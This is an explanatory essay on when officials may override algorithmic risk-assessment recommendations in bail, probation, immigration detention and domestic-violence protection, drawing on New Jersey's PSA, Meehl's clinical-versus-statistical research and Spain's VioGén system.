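# When people may override an algorithm's recommendation in decisions about rights

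## How officials can depart from a model's recommendation

Public officials often have a statistical estimate of risk when they decide about a person's liberty or safety. A judge setting bail may see a score for the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Probation officers use points scales to decide how closely to supervise someone, and Spanish police use a system called VioGén to grade the danger a woman faces from a violent partner. These decisions are rights-critical because they can take away, or fail to protect, a person's liberty, safety, family life, home or livelihood.

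Such tools usually produce a recommendation, which is a proposed action or risk level for the case. An official with authority over the case can follow the recommendation or override it by deciding otherwise. But people also shape the recommendation before it reaches the official, and much of that influence goes unrecorded in the case file.

### One bail case, from record to decision

In January 2017 police in Ocean County, New Jersey, arrested a twenty-year-old man and charged him with attempting to sexually assault a girl, eleven at the time, who lived about 100 feet away. A new state law had just made release before trial the normal outcome. For most charges, a judge could detain a defendant only if the prosecutor showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would be enough. *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a ruling by the state's Appellate Division, describes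 what happened next.

Police used the man's fingerprints to run an automated search of criminal and court databases. The search supplied answers for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that New Jersey and other American jurisdictions use. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that supports the tool's users, lists nine factors, including age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. The tool assigns points to each answer and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for a raised risk of violence.

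C.W. had no adult convictions, no pending charge and no missed court date. On the PSA, he scored 1 for risk of failing to appear and 2 for risk of new criminal activity, with no violence flag. These scores left out his juvenile record, because the PSA does not count juvenile records. A family court had found him delinquent for an attempted sexual assault in 2009 and, after two probation violations, had ordered three years' confinement. He was also in the highest of three risk tiers under the state's sex-offender law, though that classification was partly under review at the time.

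The next step converts scores into a recommendation. New Jersey does this with a "decision-making framework" that also takes the charge into account. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a grid for the same tool, C.W.'s two scores would lead to release without supervision. In New Jersey, his one-page report read "Release Not Recommended", with home detention and electronic monitoring as the fallback. Nobody at the appeal could explain the difference. The developers' training slides listed charges, including sexual assault, for which detention would usually be appropriate whatever the scores. The defence argued that the charge alone had triggered the recommendation. The state's lawyers did not know whether that was true, and the court did not resolve the question.

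At the hearing, the prosecutor urged the judge to look past the low scores, and the defence argued for trusting them. The judge released C.W. to home detention with electronic monitoring, then tightened the terms the same day after learning how near the girl lived. The judge relied on the scores but overrode the recommendation, while the prosecutor supported the recommendation but discounted the scores. Because "overriding the algorithm" could describe either position, it helps to distinguish the score from the recommendation.

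The New Jersey Appellate Division sent the case back. It held that a judge must consider the recommendation and may reject it, but that this judge had given too little explanation. The written reasons mentioned the low scores but not the recommendation. The law required an explanation for departing from the recommendation, and the New Jersey Legislature's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021) still contained that requirement. The file also lacked details about the probation violations.

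People could have changed the outcome at almost every step. Police choose between a summons and a warrant, and the New Jersey Judiciary told state legislators in 2026 that only a warrant makes detention possible. Staff who score the PSA have to classify old and new charges. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a charge counts as violent if it appears on a local list, and staff rescore that part when a prosecutor changes the charge from nonviolent to violent. If they cannot tell whether a conviction from another state was violent, they don't count it as violent. Local policymakers decide what each pair of scores should lead to. If a prosecutor doesn't ask for detention, the defendant goes free. An appeal court can also send the judge's decision back.

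### Points scales, learned models and cut-offs

Some risk tools are simple enough to work out on paper. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the table that Kentucky used for bail from 2011 to 2013. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points to a defendant's score. A missed court date, past misdemeanour convictions, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse each added 2. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the "moderate" band. Lacking a "verified sufficient means of support" added 1 more point, which moved the defendant into the "high" band. The boundary between 13 and 14 is a cut-off, the score at which the recommendation changes.

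Other models learn their own rules from past cases. The Pennsylvania parole board's system is a random forest, which combines many decision trees fitted to old records. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed criminal justice tools and identified no other machine-learning system in use. Most of the other tools use older statistical methods. The PSA's weights, for instance, appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

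An official can see which answer pushed a points table's total over the threshold, which is much harder to do with a random forest. This difference matters less for overriding than one might expect, because in both cases the official must decide whether to act on a result computed from recorded facts. If nobody entered a juvenile record, neither result will reflect it.

Kentucky also shows that a recommendation can change judges' decisions even when the scoring stays the same. In June 2011 the legislature recommended release without money bail for defendants with low and moderate scores, and made no recommendation for those with high scores. Before then, about 90 per cent of cases had scored low or moderate, but judges had waived money bail in only 32 per cent of those. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high scores. McKay reports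 that lenient decisions rose by half just below the cut-off and did not change just above it. Albright suggests that judges became more lenient because they could now share the blame for a bad release with the legislature.

### The kinds of override

The American federal probation service has unusually explicit rules on overriding. After conviction, its officers score each person on 15 items, for a total between 0 and 18. A score of 0 to 5 is classed as low risk, 6 to 9 as low/moderate, 10 to 12 as moderate, and 13 or more as high. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) describe how officers may depart from this classification in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*.

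Federal officers may override the tool upward, treating a case as riskier than the tool did, or downward, treating it as less risky. A discretionary override rests on the officer's own judgement of the case and needs a full written justification. A policy override applies to groups that the rules specify in advance: people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal histories. Both types need approval from a supervisor, who can block good departures as well as bad ones.

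These categories are not always kept separate in practice. Cohen and colleagues analysed the written reasons for 3,121 overrides recorded as discretionary and found that 45 per cent rested on policy grounds. Anyone relying on those labels to count how often officers used their judgement would have been badly misled.

New Jersey applies a policy override earlier, when the recommendation is made. Since 2022 its law has required pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges. The judge still makes the decision, and can order detention only if the prosecutor asks for it. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* accepts that local policymakers may want special guidance for some charges, including domestic violence, because the PSA estimates only the general chance of a new offence or a new violent offence. It also advises them to keep such exceptions few, because they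 may otherwise overshadow the rule.

A one-way override rule lets officials change the recommendation in one direction only. For example, an officer might be allowed to raise a victim's level of protection but not lower it. The New Orleans grid makes a similar one-way adjustment automatically, since a violence flag raises the risk level by one and nothing on the grid lowers it. Federal probation officers may override in either direction, but they nearly always raise the risk level. In a later study of 259,571 people, *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) counted 27,480 overrides, or 10.6 per cent, nearly all of them upward. Researchers have used later arrests to test whether these upward overrides make decisions more accurate.

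### Changing the answers, or changing the tool

The overrides described so far leave a record of both the recommendation and the different decision. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) found a good deal of activity that leaves no such record. She interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, where officers score defendants and write a report for the judge.

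In Virginia, an officer can formally depart from the model's recommendation by entering a different one and justifying it in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, officers should not do this in more than 15 per cent of cases. Some stay under the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances to the court instead.

Other officials change the model's inputs. One officer told Riley about altering the answers on employment and drug history for borderline defendants to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answers if they seemed legitimate. Answers to these questions depend partly on the officer's judgment. In one office, an officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague required 30 and excluded odd jobs. An honest disagreement over a definition can therefore have the same effect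 on the recommendation as deliberately changing an answer.

Riley calls all of this overriding. A narrower use of the term is better for questions of accountability, because an officer who alters an answer changes the recommendation itself. The judge then receives what looks like the tool's ordinary output, with no sign that anybody disagreed with it. A court or a defence lawyer can at least challenge an open override.

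Even when an official overrides a recommendation openly, others may disregard the override. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk of reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) relays reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score when opposing parole.

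An agency can also rewrite the tool. The risk assessment at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until the agency removed release as an option in 2017. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to measure its effect and found that releases fell from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers could still order release, but doing so now always meant going against the tool, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Detention could rise without any official overriding a recommendation, so a count of individual overrides would miss the most important decision, the agency's change to the tool.

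### What a cut-off assumes about errors

Every cut-off produces two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a dangerous case rated safe, such as a violent man whom the police leave alone. A false positive is a safe case rated dangerous, such as a defendant jailed although he would have come to court and harmed nobody. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous cases but also flags more safe ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of cut-off normative. Data can show how many errors of each kind will follow, but somebody has to decide how bad each kind is.

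The simplest way to make that decision explicit is to compare expected costs. Let p be the probability of harm if the official does nothing, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Intervening is a mistake only if the case was safe, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Intervening is the better choice when

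(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless intervention, the cut-off for intervening is a risk of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 per cent. For 100 people who each carry that risk, intervening with all of them means 95 needless interventions, a total harm of 95 if each counts as 1. Intervening with none of them means 5 missed cases at 19 each, which is also 95. At a 6 per cent risk, intervening does less harm than doing nothing (94 against 114), and at 4 per cent it does more (96 against 76). If the two errors were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50 per cent.

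The calculation assumes that intervening always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, it avoids only half of C_FN, and the cut-off in the example rises to about 9.5 per cent. The cost of a false positive also depends on the intervention. A ratio of 19 to 1 may be reasonable for an extra police patrol, but it has surprising results for jail. Among defendants whom New Jersey released between 2021 and 2023, about 8 per cent of those without a violence flag faced a new violent charge, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. If even that group were judged by its average rate, a 5 per cent cut-off would send all of them to jail.

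An official who rejects a recommendation may be disputing the probability or the weight given to the consequences. The prosecutor in C.W.'s case disputed the probability, arguing that the scores were too low because they left out the juvenile record. Some of the Virginia officers were weighing consequences. One told Riley that he or she did not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offences because of "the optics", and another wanted the judge to be responsible for any release in a rape case so that pretrial staff would not be blamed. These consequences matter to the officers, but a legislature would not take them into account when setting a cut-off.

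There are four competing views on overriding a model's recommendation. The first is that officials should depart from it only for rare and decisive facts, because a consistent rule predicts better than the exceptions people make to it. The second is that officials should be freer to add protection than to take it away where missing a danger could lead to a death. The third is that a person whose rights are at stake deserves a decision about his or her own circumstances, so officials should judge each case freely and treat the recommendation as one piece of evidence among others. The fourth is that the power to override cannot make a bad tool safe, because officials too often fail to catch a model's errors.

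## The case for overriding rarely

On this view, an official should follow a validated model unless it doesn't account for a decisive fact. A model is validated when someone has compared its predictions with what later happened to people whose records were not used to build it. Supporters accept that even a validated model will make many mistakes, but they claim that officials who adjust its output case by case usually make more.

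The philosophers Bishop and Trout write that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to follow the result of a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to work out.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The evidence begins with a study of parole that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. For each of 3,000 offenders in Illinois, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the person's previous record, were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

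Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided. In Recht's figures, the count did as well as or better than the psychiatrists at predicting both.

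In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, somebody thinks the facts over and reaches a conclusion, while in statistical prediction, a fixed rule converts them into a forecast using past rates. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and he wanted both methods to use the same information. He found about 20 such comparisons, and the clinicians were not clearly more accurate in any of them.

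By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' experience made little difference to their accuracy.

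In most of these studies, the clinicians also had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used only one aptitude score and the school grades. The counsellors were about as accurate as the formula for female students and less accurate for male students.

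When a formula and human judgment prove equally accurate, Grove and Meehl would use the formula because it is cheaper. That is reasonable for college admissions, but less so where liberty is at stake, since a person might well prefer a human decision. Still, these ties undercut the idea that long experience and a face-to-face meeting must make an official more accurate than a formula.

Newer evidence on offending supports the same conclusion. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that tested both methods directly, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores predicted later offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did.

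### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. No sensible person would keep the 84 per cent estimate. Psychologists call this "the broken leg case", and use the term for any rare, decisive fact that a model does not take into account.

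Officials can easily persuade themselves that they have found a "broken leg", a fact the algorithm missed that justifies overriding it. Grove and Meehl point out that the original example is unusual because anyone can check whether the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows how a cast limits a person's movements. A parole board member's feeling that a prisoner has changed offers neither kind of certainty.

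The main argument for overriding rarely is arithmetical. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. They are not, so their departures from the formula must tend to be mistakes.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. In many disagreements, the clinician has weighed the ordinary facts differently, without finding a special one. A larger number of these bad disagreements could hide good broken-leg overrides. In an invented example, an official and a formula disagree about 200 cases, and the formula is right in 120 of them. In 20 of the 200, the official has found something like a broken leg and is right 15 times. In the other 180, the official is right only 65 times.

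| Policy for the 200 disputed cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Official decides all of them | 80 |
| Official decides, but may not use broken-leg facts | 70 |
| Formula decides all of them | 120 |
| Formula decides, except in the 20 broken-leg cases | 130 |

The best policy is to follow the formula by default and make exceptions for facts that somebody can name and check. Banning these "broken-leg" overrides while leaving officials free to override for any other reason would give the worst result. Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for broken-leg overrides, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) later developed a way to measure whether real overrides improve accuracy.

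### Judges against a model in New York

Most of the older studies had a flaw that is serious for bail decisions. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come to court. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes researchers can observe. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to compare judges with a model despite this problem.

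"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses records of 758,027 defendants whom New York City police arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk from age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on defendants it had not seen. The paper's headline figures for "crime" in New York therefore measure missed court dates. In the 2017 working-paper version, judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

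A judge might have known that some defendants were dangerous and released them anyway, out of a strong dislike of jailing people. The researchers could test this because cases reach judges more or less by chance, depending on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If strict judges differ only in jailing people at a lower level of risk, they should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the rest.

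Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed more defendants than those in the most lenient fifth. They could have chosen all the extra defendants from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

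The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model re-ranked all defendants. Its ranking would have cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.8 per cent fewer people with the same number of missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the team had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done from the behaviour of similar defendants who were released. The broad result held under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges had but the data lacked. It also held, with smaller gains, for 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large counties elsewhere in the United States.

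The New York result is relevant to overrides because the judges already had a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the study compared a better model with people who were free to depart from a simpler one. An ordinary logistic regression, a much older statistical method, also outperformed the judges, so the gains did not depend on especially advanced machine learning.

Perhaps the judges were pursuing aims the model ignored. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a suitable re-ranking could reduce both violent crime and racial disparities. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later asked whether any consistent set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions, could explain the decisions in the same records. None could for at least 32 per cent of the judges, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The decisions of the remaining judges, up to 68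 per cent, may have been reasonable given what they valued.

### Why adjustments lose accuracy

Recht argues that Meehl's result is close to inevitable once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Take a group of people whose recorded facts are identical, and let q be the share who turn out to be dangerous. Somebody predicts a risk of p for all of them. If the penalty for each prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for dangerous, 0 for safe), the average penalty is

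(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part does not depend on the prediction. The first part is zero only when p equals q, so the best possible prediction is the group's rate.

Inconsistency makes predictions less accurate even when it favours neither side. Suppose the true rate is 10 per cent. A model that always predicts 10 per cent has an average squared error of 0.09. An official who predicts 0 per cent on some days and 20 per cent on others, equally often and for no good reason, also averages 10 per cent but has an average squared error of 0.10.

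Kleinberg and colleagues found signs of this in New York. They trained a second model to predict what judges would do, and then released defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. The model had no information about a defendant's demeanour or anything else that happened in the courtroom, yet it outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. The judges' departures from their own usual practice, whether caused by a bad mood or a defendant's appearance, did more harm than good.

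People also count the same fact twice. An officer may raise the estimate because a man has missed court before, even though the model has already added points for that. People also find too many exceptions. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians left to themselves make more bad corrections to a formula than good ones. Grove and Meehl blame selective memory, quoting the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". An official will remember a release that a colleague should have stopped, but has no such event to remember after a needless detention, because the harm it was meant to prevent would not have happened anyway.

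### How strong a new fact must be

Probability theory can show how much a new fact should change an estimate. If a model correctly puts 1,000 people at a 10 per cent risk, 100 of them are dangerous and 900 are safe. Suppose an official then discovers a fact that the model did not use and that is true of 45 per cent of the dangerous people and 5 per cent of the safe ones. That is 45 people in each group, so anyone the fact applies to has a 50 per cent risk.

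A weaker fact might be true of 30 per cent of the dangerous people and 20 per cent of the safe ones. It would then apply to 30 dangerous people and 180 safe ones, so the risk would rise only to about 14 per cent. If the cut-off for intervening is 30 per cent, only the first fact justifies an override.

What matters is the ratio between the two percentages, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It was 9 for the first fact and 1.5 for the second. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that a case is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe:

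new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 10 per cent risk is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, or 50 per cent, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent. A fact must have a ratio of about 3.9 to raise the risk from 10 per cent to the cut-off of 30 per cent.

The required ratio is 21 from a starting point of 2 per cent, but only about 1.3 from 25 per cent. "Override only for a broken leg" is therefore too strict a rule for cases just below the cut-off, where ordinary information can be enough to justify an override. Mistakes there also do less harm on average, because at the cut-off itself intervening and doing nothing have the same expected harm.

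The ratio has to be right for people with the same score. Otherwise an official may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a past conviction is four times as common among dangerous people as among safe people generally. An official who multiplies the odds by 4 will raise a 10 per cent risk to 31 per cent, just over the cut-off. But if the model has already counted the conviction properly, 10 per cent is the correct figure for people with both that score and that conviction. Among people with that score, the conviction is equally common in the dangerous and the safe, so the ratio is 1 and the risk should stay at 10 per cent.

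A fact left out of the model is not necessarily new information. Unstable housing, for example, may go along with missed court dates that the model has already counted. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) examines a related problem in medicine, where a doctor's suspicions can reach a model through the actions the doctor takes. It measures the value of an added item by comparing the best prediction with the item to the best prediction without it. The same test applies to an official's hunch. If a probation officer's worries have already led to recorded violations, a colleague's similar worries may add very little to the prediction.

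A fact is also weaker evidence when officials may be wrong about it. In the example with a ratio of 9, officials might always notice the fact when it is there but also wrongly see it in a tenth of the people without it. They would then report it for 50.5 per cent of dangerous people and 14.5 per cent of safe ones. The ratio would drop to about 3.5 and the risk to 28 per cent, which would no longer justify an override.

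Officials will rarely know these ratios. At the end of his 1954 book, Meehl suggested checking instead how often a clinician has been right when insisting that a case is different. If the formula has done better even in those cases, Meehl thought it wise to ignore the clinician.

### Objections and replies

Some models don't deserve this much deference. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 undisclosed variables, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Even tools that beat human judgement can be wrong about most of the people they flag. In a Palo Alto University summary of research on violence risk tools, an average of 41 per cent of people rated high risk went on to commit a violent offence. Low-risk ratings were right 91 per cent of the time, but a high figure is to be expected when most people would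 not have been violent anyway. Supporters can fairly reply that their view covers only models that have beaten the available officials. An agency therefore has to produce that comparison before telling its staff to defer.

Even a good model leaves out a great deal. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that although each decisive fact may be rare, there are many kinds of them, and together they could affect a sizeable group of people. They reply that extra information has seldom helped clinicians in practice, and that anything people can record can go into a formula. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, so fewer facts need to be left out, though some always will be. In the New Jersey bail case, the Public Safety Assessment did not count C.W.'s juvenile record of attempted sexual assault. Whether that record was decisive depends on how much more common such a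 record is among dangerous defendants than among safe ones with equally low scores, and a court is unlikely to have that figure.

Models also become less accurate over time. Recht writes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years, while technology companies retrain their systems constantly. Grove and Meehl reply to this kind of objection that a practitioner's intuitions also come from old cases, and that an agency need only have a clerk tally the formula's hits and misses. Individual overrides are a poor remedy in any case. If a court starts sending text reminders and missed appearances halve, every score is too high, and no defendant's file will show this. The agency has to correct the model. Until it does, officials who know about the change have a good reason to distrust all the scores, and a rule about rare facts does not cover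 that reason.

A policy of rare overrides is also difficult in practice because it needs officials who can still recognise the exceptional case. Recht warns that people who follow mechanical rules all day lose expertise and grow complacent. An official who has accepted the algorithm's recommendation 500 times in a row may no longer be looking for exceptions.

The most damaging objection is that a model may predict something other than what the law requires the official to decide. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because New York law limited the judge's task to a single prediction. They say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, none of which appeared in the data. Even if a model predicted reoffending better than a judge, that would not prove the judge's sentences wrong. Bail is also less simple elsewhere.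 In C.W.'s case, New Jersey law required the judge to decide whether any conditions of release would be enough, and his scores for missing court and for a new arrest did not measure whether home detention would keep the girl nearby safe.

Supporters can answer by dividing the decision into two steps, in which the official accepts the model's probability and then applies the law to everything else. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) treats medical decisions this way, with a cut-off that depends on the patient's welfare, and criticises researchers for usually treating prediction as an end in itself. Two defendants with the same 10 per cent risk could then properly receive different decisions if one of them would lose the care of a child by going to jail. Meehl's evidence gives the official good reason not to change the 10 per cent figure,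 but it has no bearing on how much weight the child should receive.

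## The case for overriding to protect: domestic violence

Overriding a model only on rare, decisive facts makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but that aim treats all mistakes alike. In domestic violence, some mistakes are much worse than others. Police who protect a woman who was in no danger waste some of their time and intrude on the life of a man who meant no harm, but they can't correct the mistake of sending a woman home to a husband who kills her. On the second view of overriding, officials should therefore be free, and sometimes required, to raise someone's protection above the level a model proposes, even where the rules forbid them to lower it.

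Spain's police, who have used VioGén since 2007, work under a rule of this kind. By January 2025 more than 31,000 officers had carried out over 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women. The interior ministry set the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), an instruction to the police that took effect on 30 June 2025.

### From the form to the level of protection

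An officer who learns of a possible offence opens a case, whether or not the woman wants to report it. Before the woman leaves the station, the officer has to complete a form called the VPR, which lists signs of danger. The officer listens to her account, looks for other evidence, such as witnesses, medical reports and police records, and only then answers each item with yes, no or "not known". Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, stresses that the form is not a questionnaire for the victim.

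The system combines the answers and assigns a level of low, medium, high or extreme. Its designers fixed the cut-offs, and it does not learn from new cases. The officer can redo the form for up to 72 hours as information comes in, and the judge and the prosecutor receive the last version with every answer listed.

At each level, the police must immediately apply that level's protective measures and those for the levels below. The table combines these rules with the caseload for 31 October 2026 from *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

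| Level | Active cases | Next routine reassessment | Some of the compulsory measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Within 60 days if a court measure is in force, otherwise 90 | Contact by phone or in person, a 24-hour police number, advice on self-protection |
| Medium | 16,405 | Within 30 days | Interview in person, occasional patrols at her home, work and children's school |
| High | 1,026 | Within 7 days | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for a tracking device |
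| Extreme | 20 | Within 72 hours | Permanent protection in person, intensive control of the man's movements |

Officers use a second form, the VPER, for these reassessments, and it produces a new automatic risk level. In cases at medium risk or above, they must complete the first VPER after the court's first decision on protection and within 15 days of the original assessment. If the man attacks again or breaches a court order, officers go back to the VPR.

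The system also checks for combinations of answers that point to very serious or lethal violence. It marks these cases as being of "special relevance" and generates a notice recommending that the court order further assessments. When such a case is rated medium or high risk, officers must wait at least seven days before the first reassessment (VPER). The Ministerio del Interior wants to keep the risk level, and with it the woman's protection, from dropping suddenly during the most critical days.

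### When officers may raise the level

Paragraph 3.8 of the instruction lets officers raise the automatic level but not lower it. To raise it, they must rely on signs that the form's indicators do not reflect and consider the change necessary to protect the victim better. Paragraph 6.2 repeats the rule for reassessments and adds that officers should weigh information in VioGén from other institutions. In the terms used for American probation, this is a discretionary override under a one-way rule.

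To raise the risk level, an officer must point to a sign that is not on the form. Threats are already on it, so on a plain reading an officer who thinks VioGén gives them too little weight cannot raise the level for that reason alone. A neighbour's report that the man has just sold his furniture and given away his dog could count, if no indicator covers it. The Spanish rule is looser than the one Grove and Meehl recommended, because such a fact need not be as decisive as Meehl's broken leg. Neither paragraph requires a supervisor's approval, which American federal probation officers need for every override.

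The rule allows officers to raise a risk level but does not require them to. Officers can also add protection without raising the level, because paragraph 5.6 allows any further measure they think will help. An officer could send patrols past the home of a woman whose risk level is low. That helps her now, but her next reassessment may still be three months away, whereas raising her level would bring it within 30 days.

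Despite the ban on lowering the risk level, police can close some cases without waiting for the form to produce a lower one. They close a case at any level if something makes protection unnecessary or impossible, such as the man's death or his imprisonment in conditions that keep him physically away from the woman. These are broken-leg facts that point to lower risk, and anybody can check them. Officers may also close a case at low or medium if the woman repeatedly refuses protection and no court measure is in force, though they must first look into why she is refusing. They may not treat a medium-risk case as low because the man seems harmless.

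### Why "no appreciable risk" disappeared

Until 2025 VioGén had a fifth risk level, "no appreciable risk", below "low". It was meant to describe the risk in the general population, with no specific factor increasing it. The Ministerio del Interior abolished it, partly because some women classified at this level were later assaulted, sometimes seriously. The lowest level now represents the risk to an average woman among victims. This is a more sensible baseline, because a woman whose partner has already attacked her is at higher risk than the general population.

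The new label is more accurate, but the new rules increase protection for some women and may reduce it for others. Under the old rules, which Molina Sánchez summarises, police reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days and cases of no appreciable risk every 90. The interval for low-risk cases now depends on whether a court measure is in force. A woman whom the old system would have rated at no appreciable risk is now reassessed 30 days sooner if she has a restraining order. A woman whom it would have rated at low risk may now wait 30 days longer if she has no order.

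### Two women whom the police sent home

On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat her with one of the pieces. Hemid told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, the result was "low risk", and the police accepted it, as Spanish officers nearly always do. They held her husband overnight and he was free the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, a 32-year-old mother of four, to death and then killed himself. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported the case in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (The New York Times, 2024).

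A higher risk level would have changed what the police had to do in those seven weeks. At low, they had 60 days to make a routine reassessment, and she was dead before then. At medium, they would have had to reassess her case within 30 days. That might not have saved her, and her death does not prove that an officer should have seen it coming, since other women with the same answers may have come to no harm.

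The same article describes an earlier killing near Seville. In 2016 Stefany González Escarramán, 26, told police that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. VioGén rated her at no appreciable risk. The next day a judge denied her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he stabbed her to death in front of their children.

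On 30 September 2020 Spain's National Court ordered the state to pay her family 180,000 euros because it had not adequately assessed the danger or protected her. The form's result did not exempt the state from liability. She had told the officers about the choking, and the current instruction describes attempted strangulation as a factor that significantly raises the risk of homicide. The case also shows how an error can spread, because the judge who might have corrected the police rating treated it as a reason to do nothing.

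Families who bring such claims must show that the death resulted from something the police failed to do, which is difficult to prove. Molina Sánchez proposes compensating them for the lost chance of avoiding the harm. If proper protection would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing a death, for example, the state would owe a share of the full compensation based on that chance. She would estimate these probabilities from studies of VioGén, so data from the state's own system would be used as evidence against it.

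### The duty to assess danger

The European Court of Human Rights provides the legal basis for requiring officials to go beyond a low rating in some cases. *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009) concerned a man who had attacked his wife, Nahide Opuz, and her mother for years. He ran them down with a car and later stabbed Opuz seven times, and a court only fined him for the stabbing. The women withdrew several complaints after he threatened them, and prosecutors dropped the cases. In 2002, he shot the mother dead as the two women were moving away.

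The Court applied a test from its earlier case law. A state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The words "ought to have known" matter for overrides because officers who have been told of a serious danger cannot show they were unaware of it merely by producing a form that rated the risk as low.

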